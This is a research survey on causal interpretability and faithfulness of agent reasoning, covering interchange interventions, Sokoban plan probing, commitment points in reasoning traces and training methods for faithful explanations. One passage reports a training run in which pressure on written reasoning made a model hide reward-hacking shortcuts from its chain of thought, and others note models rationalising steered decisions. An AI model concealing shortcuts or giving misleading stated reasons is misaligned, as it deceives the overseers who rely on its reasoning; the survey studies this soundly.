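Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task from psychology. An agent sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. One possible algorithm has three steps:

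1. Set B₁ to "same" if the first two objects match, and to "different" otherwise.
2. Set B₂ in the same way for the last two objects.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

To test whether a network works like this, researchers pick two inputs, called the base and the source. They run the network on the base but set the neurons that supposedly hold B₂ to the values they have on the source.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Correct answer |
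|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Two diamonds (same) | A smile and a frown (different) | No |
| Source | A diamond and a square (different) | Two smiles (same) | No |
| Base with B₂ from the source | Same | Same | Yes |

The network passes if it now answers "yes". The answer to both original inputs is "no", so copying over the source's answer would fail. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which it matches the algorithm.

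In trained networks, a variable such as B₂ rarely has its own neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping φ that converts the activations into a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers between the two runs, and convert the result back into activations. In an earlier study of a network trained on the matching task, Geiger and four co-authors found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

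### The objection from flexible mappings

A rotation is a very restricted kind of mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task passes the test for every algorithm that solves it. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer has activations leading to every possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the inputs from the activations and choose new activations that give whatever answer the algorithm requires. A network can therefore pass because of computation done by the mapping, even if the network itself doesn't implement the algorithm.

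In one of their experiments, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on the interchange test even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's real ability much more closely as training progressed.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that an algorithm a network implements in this minimal sense may still explain little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. If a child solves the matching task by comparing the two pairs, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. In an experiment from the 2025 critique, the flexible mappings failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which supports this standard. Huang,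 Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that variables with a tested causal role were better than other features at predicting whether a model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly.

Restricting φ to linear mappings does not fully solve the problem. In November 2026, Sutter and colleagues tested a rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). A linear mapping still made a language model appear to follow the rule, because the mapping joined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

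The same thing happened with a more believable hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. A linear mapping found such a variable, but ablating the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence against the model using the variable, but not proof. Passing an interchange test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and ablation and new inputs are useful further checks.

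### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

These methods are well suited to studying planning because a plan concerns actions the agent has not yet taken. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Its network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board and updates them three times before each move.

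The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever will
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever will

They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes to read these facts from a square's 32 numbers. On 1,000 other episodes, these probes did far better than probes that read the board itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five turns before moving.

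To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did, making each set from 25 designs by rotation and reflection.

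| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size redirected the agent in about 30% of cases, though their success varied widely between vectors. Almost any strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way. The results for box levels at layer 3 are more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the vectors changed the plan rather than just pushing the agent off course.

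*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the network's stored numbers represent a future push in a particular direction, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another plan replace it.

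### Splitting regret into two parts

In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues asked how well a language agent's actions fit its beliefs and values. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a 9 by 9 grid drawn in text, where it has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each turn it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, writes its reasoning, and chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

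Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about its location, the key and the door. Combining the three estimates gives a probability for each possible state. One set of probes read the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another read the last three tokens of the reasoning.

They estimated the agent's values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the preferences that would explain them. The method looks for a value g for each state such that

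P(a | s) = exp(g(sₐ)) / Σ exp(g(s_b)),

where sₐ is the state that action a leads to from s, and the sum runs over all four actions b. Actions that the agent chooses often therefore lead to states with high values. For the values before reasoning, the researchers used the action that the agent gave when it had to answer immediately.

The two estimates show how much value the agent gives up with each action. Suppose the agent has a 0.6 probability of being in cell X and a 0.4 probability of being in cell Y, and it moves left.

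| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Right | 1 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Left (chosen) | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the agent knew its cell, it would move up in X and right in Y, for an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. The total regret is therefore 5.4 − 2.2 = 3.2, and it has two parts:

- **The belief-action gap** is 3.4 − 2.2 = 1.2. The agent could have avoided this loss by choosing the best move for its own beliefs, which was up.
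- **The value of knowing the state** is 5.4 − 3.4 = 2.0. No single move could have avoided this loss without better information.

Okcu and colleagues compared these quantities before and after the agent's reasoning. The held-out columns cover 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data. Entropy measures how widely a belief spreads over the possible states.

| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
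|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, but the beliefs were more diffuse. In held-out states, the probes identified the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about its state more precise.

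### How far to trust the estimates

The agent can see the whole grid and does not need to guess where it is, so some of the uncertainty in the table must come from the probes. The final tokens of the reasoning may no longer encode the agent's location because the model can look it up in the prompt. If so, lower probe accuracy would not mean that the agent is less certain of its location.

More diffuse beliefs can also shrink the gap automatically, because averaging over many possible states tends to bring the expected values of the four moves closer together. A poor choice then appears to lose less value.

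The inferred values raise a similar problem, because the method fits them so that the agent's own actions score well. The better the fit, the smaller the gap tends to be. The values predicted 29.2% of the agent's actions in new states before reasoning, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% after it. Part of the gap's fall from 0.467 to 0.268 could therefore reflect a better fit. The method also compares only the states one move away, so it may infer the wrong values for an agent that is following a longer plan.

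Other results support the broader conclusion that the agent does not fully use the information it has. In a separate experiment with four rooms, the researchers trained the same kind of value model on the best possible moves instead of the agent's own. Its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations distinguished good moves from bad ones much more clearly than the agent's behaviour did. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked. However, the agent may have worked this out only in response to the question, and not when it chose its move.

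### The commitment point

To find out when the agent settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues stopped its reasoning at up to 80 places in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose immediately. The commitment point is the earliest of these places after which the preferred action no longer changes.

The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. Before that point, the agent changed its preferred action six times on average. Its average probability for the final choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence where the agent announced its choice. The forced choices had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

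Changes in the agent's preferred action seldom followed a corrected belief. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the agent six questions about its current state throughout its reasoning. The agent started or stopped answering any of these questions correctly in only 14 of 682 changes of preferred action. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

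Other 2026 studies also found early commitment, but they differ on what determines it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace: using a probe, forcing the model to answer at that point, and having another language model read the text. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the language model reading the text could. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, all three improved at about the same rate. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has become confident of its answer.

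In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that how early a model settled on an answer depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, gemma-4-26B often settled after 13% to 23% of its trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Okcu and colleagues' median for gpt-oss-20b falls within the second range. Okcu and colleagues also found that their agent committed later in longer traces, at a median of 60% of the trace for the longest quarter of traces and 32% for the shortest. This is consistent with an effect of difficulty if harder decisions need more reasoning.

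The studies also differ on whether commitment is sudden. For gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues found that the largest rise in confidence at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, while Okcu and colleagues saw a gradual change in the same model. This is partly because Scalena and colleagues placed the boundary at the largest rise in confidence and excluded traces in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5. A mathematical answer may also appear all at once when a calculation ends, whereas a choice between four moves can build up slowly.

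Text after the commitment point has less influence, but it can still have some. Scalena and colleagues slightly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics and then asked for its answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the changes came before the boundary, the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct text to rely on. Heavy changes after the boundary still altered 28% of the answers, so the model was using that part of the trace.

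### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then intervened on both the reasoning and the activations. In the first experiment, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave the move from the copied reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much was copied, and gave its original move for the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

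In the second experiment, the researchers added to the agent's own reasoning one sentence that introduced a double-check and gave the agent's second choice as the correct move. The agent then had to answer immediately.

| Agent's confidence in its eventual move | Switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

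A similar sentence that named no move changed the agent's preference in only 9.6% of cases, so the content mattered. But the agent had no chance to write a correction, as reasoning models often do after a planted error. The sentence that did name a move also gave the answer directly, so the agent may have copied it instead of reconsidering the grid.

For the activations, the researchers chose the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer. A probe could read from these how decided the agent was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the trace. Changing the same activations had much less effect than changing the text:

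- Steering towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly the same rate as a random vector.
- Replacing a few dimensions with those from another decision never produced the other decision's move.
- Replacing all the activations in the window did so in 20.8% of cases, at the layer where it worked best.

These failures do not show that the agent ignores the information. The probe measured how decided the agent was, which may depend on different activations than its preference for a particular move does. The model could also still read the prompt and the rest of its reasoning, which the researchers left unchanged. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, Bush and colleagues changed the plan at the squares where the network stored it and repeated most of the change at every step. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering vector known to work on this model, so they could not check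 whether their procedure could detect an effect.

Activation changes have worked better in other language models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the answer from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed whether its answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one logic task. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, though making an answer wrong is easier than making the model give a chosen answer.

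Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the direction associated with the decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model's later reasoning often gave plausible justifications for the new decision instead of resisting it, even though the steering had caused it.

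## Building agents whose stated reasons drive their actions

When steering reverses a model's decision, the model will often justify the new decision, so developers cannot assume that an agent's stated reasons produced its action. They can check each explanation afterwards or try to build the agent so that its stated reasons drive its actions. One approach passes the decision through an explicit causal model that people can inspect. Another trains the language model until its action depends on its reasoning trace.

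### Scoring actions with a learned causal graph

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPlan*, used an explicit causal model in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. Small language models often propose impossible actions in this game, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up. CausalPlan corrects them with a causal graph learned from recorded games, unlike the hand-drawn graphs of action influence models:

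1. Record 200,000 steps of play by an agent already trained on the game. Describe each step with yes-or-no features, such as whether a cook is holding an onion.
2. Train a network to predict the agent's next action from the current features and its previous action. Training also gives each possible arrow a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the feature influences the action.
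3. In a new game, have the language model propose actions, each with a probability p.
4. Give each proposal a causal score c by adding the weights of the arrows from all features that are currently true.
5. Compute γp + (1 − γ)c for each proposal, convert the results to probabilities with the softmax function, and draw an action.

Suppose a cook has just picked up an onion and the pot already contains two. In one learned graph, picking up an onion has an arrow of weight 0.6 to putting it in the pot and one of weight 0.5 to placing it on the counter. The two onions already in the pot add 0.9 to the pot's score. If no other arrows apply, the causal scores are 1.5 for the pot and 0.5 for the counter. With γ = 0.5, a language model that prefers the counter by 0.6 to 0.4 then chooses the pot 60% of the time.

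If the language model proposes no valid action, the system takes the action with the highest causal score. Low scores alone do not trigger this fallback.

The table shows average scores over five kitchens, with each model playing alongside five kinds of trained partner.

| Language model | Without CausalPlan | With CausalPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 75.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama-8B | 89.5 | 103.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 96.3 | 125.3 |
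| Llama-70B | 128.3 | 150.7 |

Scores rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and kitchen, and the gain for Llama-70B was equivalent to about one extra soup per game. Some of the improvement came from splitting one prompt into two, which raised Llama-8B's score in the smallest kitchen from 110.7 to 121.3. Adding the causal scores then raised it to 141.3, and adding the fallback raised it to 150.7.

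### When the graph is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues also learned a graph from games played by Llama-8B, a much weaker player. This graph had no arrow from picking up an onion to putting it in the pot. In the example above, removing only that arrow would lower the probability of choosing the pot from 60% to about 52%. With this graph, Llama-8B scored 125.3 in the smallest kitchen, hardly better than with no graph.

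Even the better graph describes the recorded agent more than the kitchen, because the method learns it by predicting what that agent does next. For example, the graph has an arrow of weight 0.7 from delivering soup to picking up an onion, which is a sensible habit but not a rule of the game. The weights also measure only whether a feature matters, so a feature that discourages an action can raise that action's score. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true graph, but the proof assumes that the data include every relevant cause, and their features cover the cooks and pots but not the counters.

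Despite these errors, the active arrows always show correctly what raised an action's causal score, because the system computed the score from them. If a spurious arrow leads the agent to react to what its partner is holding, an explanation based on that arrow is faithful to the agent but wrong about the game. The arrows do not explain the language model's share of the decision, including which actions it proposed. The experiments measured only scores and invalid actions, so they do not show whether anyone could use the graph to predict what the agent will do.

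### Training a driving model to be consistent

Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into actions for a robot or car. Foutter and colleagues trained one that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it, and then outputs a path for the car. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness.

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the image to affect the path only through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera shows. For the named manoeuvre z₃, the condition is

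p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′),

where a is the path, o the image, and z₁ and z₂ the earlier parts of the text. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the image, text and path fit together, so a judge can assess it from recordings.

Foutter and colleagues considered the mechanistic kind impractical to train for directly and used the behavioural kind as a substitute. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a small vision-language model that checks five pairs:

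- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Pinocchio learned from labels by a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. It reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on new examples. The driving model then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

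−(average distance from the expert's path) + Σ λ log c,

where c is the critic's probability that a pair is consistent, λ is a weight, and the sum covers the five pairs. A pair that the critic considers 90% likely to be consistent costs about 0.1, and one at 10% costs 2.3. A further reward encouraged the model to keep to the required format.

The models trained on American driving data. These are the results on about 20,000 German scenes, where a trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks:

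| Training reward | Path error | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Path error | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Path error and a test with swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Path error and agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Path error and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces but lost a little accuracy. However, Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so a model could score better by learning to match Gemini's mistakes. The table also cannot show that the swap test failed, because making a path depend on its text doesn't necessarily make the two look more consistent to a judge.

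Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for the existing driving model Alpamayo-1.5, a reported 1.6-fold improvement. These tests change the image and let the model write its own text, so they do not establish mechanistic faithfulness.

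*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in yet another sense, to mean that the available evidence supports each step. The system finds unsupported steps and rewrites them before the agent acts. This can prevent mistakes, but a well-supported step may still not influence the action.

### Rewarding steps that change the answer

Other researchers have turned the trace edits described earlier into training signals. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact in the same style and let the model write the rest again. The score of step i is

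sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾),

where q is the question, a the original answer, r the original trace and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the altered one. If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

The researchers keep altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8. A lower score usually means that the model ignored the inserted fact or corrected itself, and a higher score usually means that the text is incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on the text after the inserted fact, giving more weight to traces with higher scores. To protect accuracy, they add the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring traces. A penalty also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

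In the table, each arrow runs from a model fine-tuned only for accuracy to one fine-tuned with LIFT.

| Model | Mathematics, average score | Mathematics, accuracy | Yes-or-no questions, average score | Yes-or-no questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

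Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, although Mistral's nine-point drop in mathematics looks too large to ignore. The trade-off was much clearer when they removed the training on correct answers. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score then rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

The score may rise because the model relies more on its reasoning, but it may also rise because the model has become easier to derail. The way the training data is selected makes the second explanation more likely, because it discards most traces in which the model noticed the irrelevant fact and recovered. Adding correct answers works against this, since they may not follow from the derailed reasoning before them.

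The models also became more sensitive to truncation, which inserts no false text, and to replacing a step while keeping the later ones. This is somewhat reassuring because LIFT doesn't directly train for either. Swaroop and colleagues still warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) describes a newer method that trains on traces with correct answers and encourages each step to follow from the earlier steps it logically builds on.

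### Rewarding a decision that changes when reasoning is cut short

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried a similar idea on an action. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time. The reward for a decision is

r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the one after truncated reasoning. A correct decision therefore earns 1, or 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the trace.

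In the results for Qwen3-8B, macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and silence equal importance.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned to decide without reasoning | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
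| Reasoning, rewarded for accuracy | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Reasoning, rewarded for accuracy and dependence | 0.549 | 25.4% | 47.4% |

The best version has no reasoning to inspect. The three versions with reasoning differ from each other no more than repeated training runs do, and the reward for depending on the reasoning did not increase that dependence.

Part of the problem was the training method, which compares eight attempts at each decision and provides no learning signal if all eight earn the same reward. This happened in about 15 of every 16 groups of eight. Making the attempts more varied cut this to about 3 in 16, but performance still did not improve.

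The measure also had a deeper flaw, which was that the model could often earn the bonus whatever its reasoning contained. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than with truncation alone. Disrupting the reasoning in any way seems to push the model towards what it does without reasoning, which is to speak almost every time. Silence is usually correct, so this shift would often change the decision. The original reasoning did have a modest effect of its own, since keeping its first half moved decisions back towards those made with the full trace.

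With only two possible actions, the bonus also favours traces that point to the wrong action until late, whether or not that makes them better explanations. If the final decision is correct, a different decision based on the truncated trace must be wrong.

### When the text misstates the reason

An action can depend on the trace and still have a misleading explanation. Suppose a car moves left whenever it writes "the lane ahead is blocked", and writes this whenever the vehicle in front is slow. Editing the sentence would change the car's path, so the trace would pass a test of dependence, but a passenger who read it would get the wrong reason. To discover this, a researcher would have to speed up the vehicle in front and see whether the sentence disappears.

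A faithful trace needs two links, one from the real cause to the text and one from the text to the action. LIFT and Why2Speak reward only the second link. Pinocchio compares the text with the image, which could expose a false claim about a blocked lane but would not flag a true statement that had nothing to do with the decision.

Training can also damage the first link. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the shortcuts themselves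 increased by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

Foutter and colleagues' reward also applies to written reasoning. Their model could raise its consistency score by driving as it had written, or by leaving out statements that conflicted with the path it was going to take anyway. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to overwrite the text and check whether the path changes.

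## How the methods are evaluated

Researchers can test one explanation from a self-driving car by overwriting its stated reason and checking whether the car's path changes. To compare explanation methods, they need a measure they can apply to many explanations. The measures in use support very different claims, and a false explanation can score well on several of them.

### A false explanation that predicts correctly

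da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, added eight extra features to the four physical ones in Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. During training, the extra features indicated the best action. At test time, they were only noise. An agent that saw all 12 features had an average return of 416 under training conditions and 15 in the test. An agent that saw only the physical features scored 500 in both.

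A simplified version shows how an explanation of such an agent can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the only extra feature is an arrow that always points the way the pole is leaning, and the agent pushes the cart whichever way the arrow points. A method then explains one of its moves: "It pushed right because the pole was leaning right."

1. The explanation is persuasive, because pushing the cart under a leaning pole is the sensible thing to do.
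2. It predicts ordinary behaviour. On 100 recorded steps, the pole's lean correctly predicts all 100 pushes.
3. It fails under intervention. A researcher reverses the arrow at each of those steps and leaves the pole alone. The explanation predicts that every push will stay the same, but the agent reverses all 100.

As with the Pong agents, more recordings of ordinary play would not reveal the mistake. *Breaking the Chain* takes this problem into account when scoring language models that fill in a checklist and then give a verdict. One score is the share of verdicts that match what the checklist implies. A stricter score also requires a match after a researcher edits the checklist, because a model could reach a matching verdict without using the checklist.

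### What each measure can support

The last column of the table shows how the false explanation of the pole-balancing agent would fare.

| Measure | What a good score supports | Result for the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in action after removing highly ranked features | The action depends on those features | Fails, because hiding the lean leaves the push unchanged |
| Recovery of a cause planted in advance | The method can find causes of that kind | Fails, if the researcher planted the arrow |
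| Prediction of the agent's behaviour under new interventions | The explanation holds for the kinds of change tested | Fails once the lean and the arrow disagree |
| People's ability to predict the agent or find its flaw | The explanation helps people with that task | Passes if the questions come from ordinary play |
| Stated preference | People like or trust the explanation | Probably passes |
| Score from a language-model judge | The text meets the judge's criteria | Probably passes, unless the judge sees the test results |

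Removing features is a quick way to catch the mistake, but it has the same weaknesses as saliency maps. Unnatural inputs may change the action by themselves, and hiding one of two interchangeable features may change nothing. Hiding some low-ranked features for comparison gives an idea of how much the disruption itself matters.

When researchers plant a cause and the agent uses it, they know the right answer. The fall from 416 to 15 is good evidence that the Cartpole agent used the extra features. But a method that finds planted causes may not find causes that nobody planted. The cue that Greydanus and colleagues hid occupied a few pixels of its own, whereas the Pong agents' shortcut involved a paddle that any observer would expect them to watch.

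Predicting the agent's behaviour under new interventions comes closest to testing the causal claim itself. Atrey and colleagues did this for saliency maps by altering the score in Amidar. The result still depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. A researcher who always moved the pole and the arrow together would not discover that the false explanation was wrong.

### Comparing with random scores

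A good result also means little if the comparison is too easy. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their causal explanations had 82% lower variance than random ones. Their method trains a model f to predict the next state from the current state s and the action a. It then scores each feature i by the average size of a derivative:

Iᵢ = E[ |∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ| ].

The researchers measured how much these scores varied between similar states. In Cartpole the variance was 0.003, compared with 0.076 for random scores, a reduction of 96%. In Lunar Lander it was 0.023, compared with 0.074, a reduction of 68%. The average reduction was 82%.

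Almost any method would beat this baseline. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the agent does. A method that always gave the pole's angle a score of 1 and everything else 0 would have zero variance, a 100% reduction, even for the agent that follows the arrow. Stability can also be a fault, because if an agent relies on different features in two similar states, a faithful explanation should differ between them.

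The formula also falls short as an explanation of the agent because it does not contain the policy. The derivative measures how the environment responds to a feature, so an accurate model would give the same scores to any two agents that take the same action in a given state, whatever their reasons. It would also give no credit to the eight extra features in the Cartpole experiment, because they do not move the cart, even though one agent failed when they stopped being informative.

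The model can probably show what would happen immediately after another action, since its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the real next states in both tasks. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues could have tested the feature scores as explanations by computing them for their own 12-feature agent, where the shortcut was known, and comparing them with the results of a method that examines the policy.

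### Benchmarks with known causes

For most trained models, nobody knows the true effect of each feature. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, solve this by writing the structural causal model that generates the data. The benchmark's three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction. In the CV dataset, the causal model generates a candidate's characteristics, and a language model turns them into a CV. The model being explained then rates how qualified the candidate is.

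To measure the effect of one characteristic, the benchmark changes it, updates everything that depends on it, keeps the noise fixed and has the language model write the CV again. The true effect is

f(new text) − f(original text),

where f gives the judging model's probabilities. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the new text.

Many methods produce scores on their own scales, so Toker and colleagues also measure order-faithfulness, which is how often a method ranks two changes correctly. Suppose changing a candidate's experience raises the probability of "qualified" by 0.30 and changing their race raises it by 0.05. A method that scores the two changes 8 and 3 ranks them correctly, even though neither score is close to the true effect.

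Across five models, the best methods overall were based on matching, which estimates an effect by comparing the text with similar texts in which the characteristic differs. They worked best when they used a model fine-tuned on the dataset to measure similarity, but even these methods left substantial room for improvement. On CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, many popular methods did no better than a simple form of matching.

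Toker and colleagues also found that some language models, including GPT-4o, barely responded to changes in demographic characteristics, although these had effects in the causal model. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o should therefore attribute little of its output to them. A method that perfectly learned the causes in the data could still misdescribe GPT-4o. The benchmark's main limitation for agents is that it covers only single judgements of synthetic texts, so an action cannot affect later observations.

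The Crafter benchmark of Kim and colleagues covers agents, but only three policies in one game. It has 10 "why" questions, 11 "what if" questions, 10 questions about what would change the agent's behaviour and 10 about its plans. The researchers do not know in advance what caused each action, so they take the right answers from the policy's behaviour.

Testing claims on the policy gave a score of 46%. The best score without such tests was 20%, from a dashboard that only displayed the output of several explanation tools. When the researchers used claim testing and general reflection to revise the same drafts, claim testing did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The comparison may favour claim testing somewhat, because the method and the benchmark both involve editing the game state and observing what the policy does. The researchers also had no control system that ran the policy equally often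 without testing particular claims.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a method can score well on a test by using general knowledge instead of knowledge of the model being explained. They used three familiar datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending. They scored explanations on how well they helped predict whether an edit would raise or lower a classifier's output, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model that never consulted the classifiers scored 0.74, higher than any method that consulted them.

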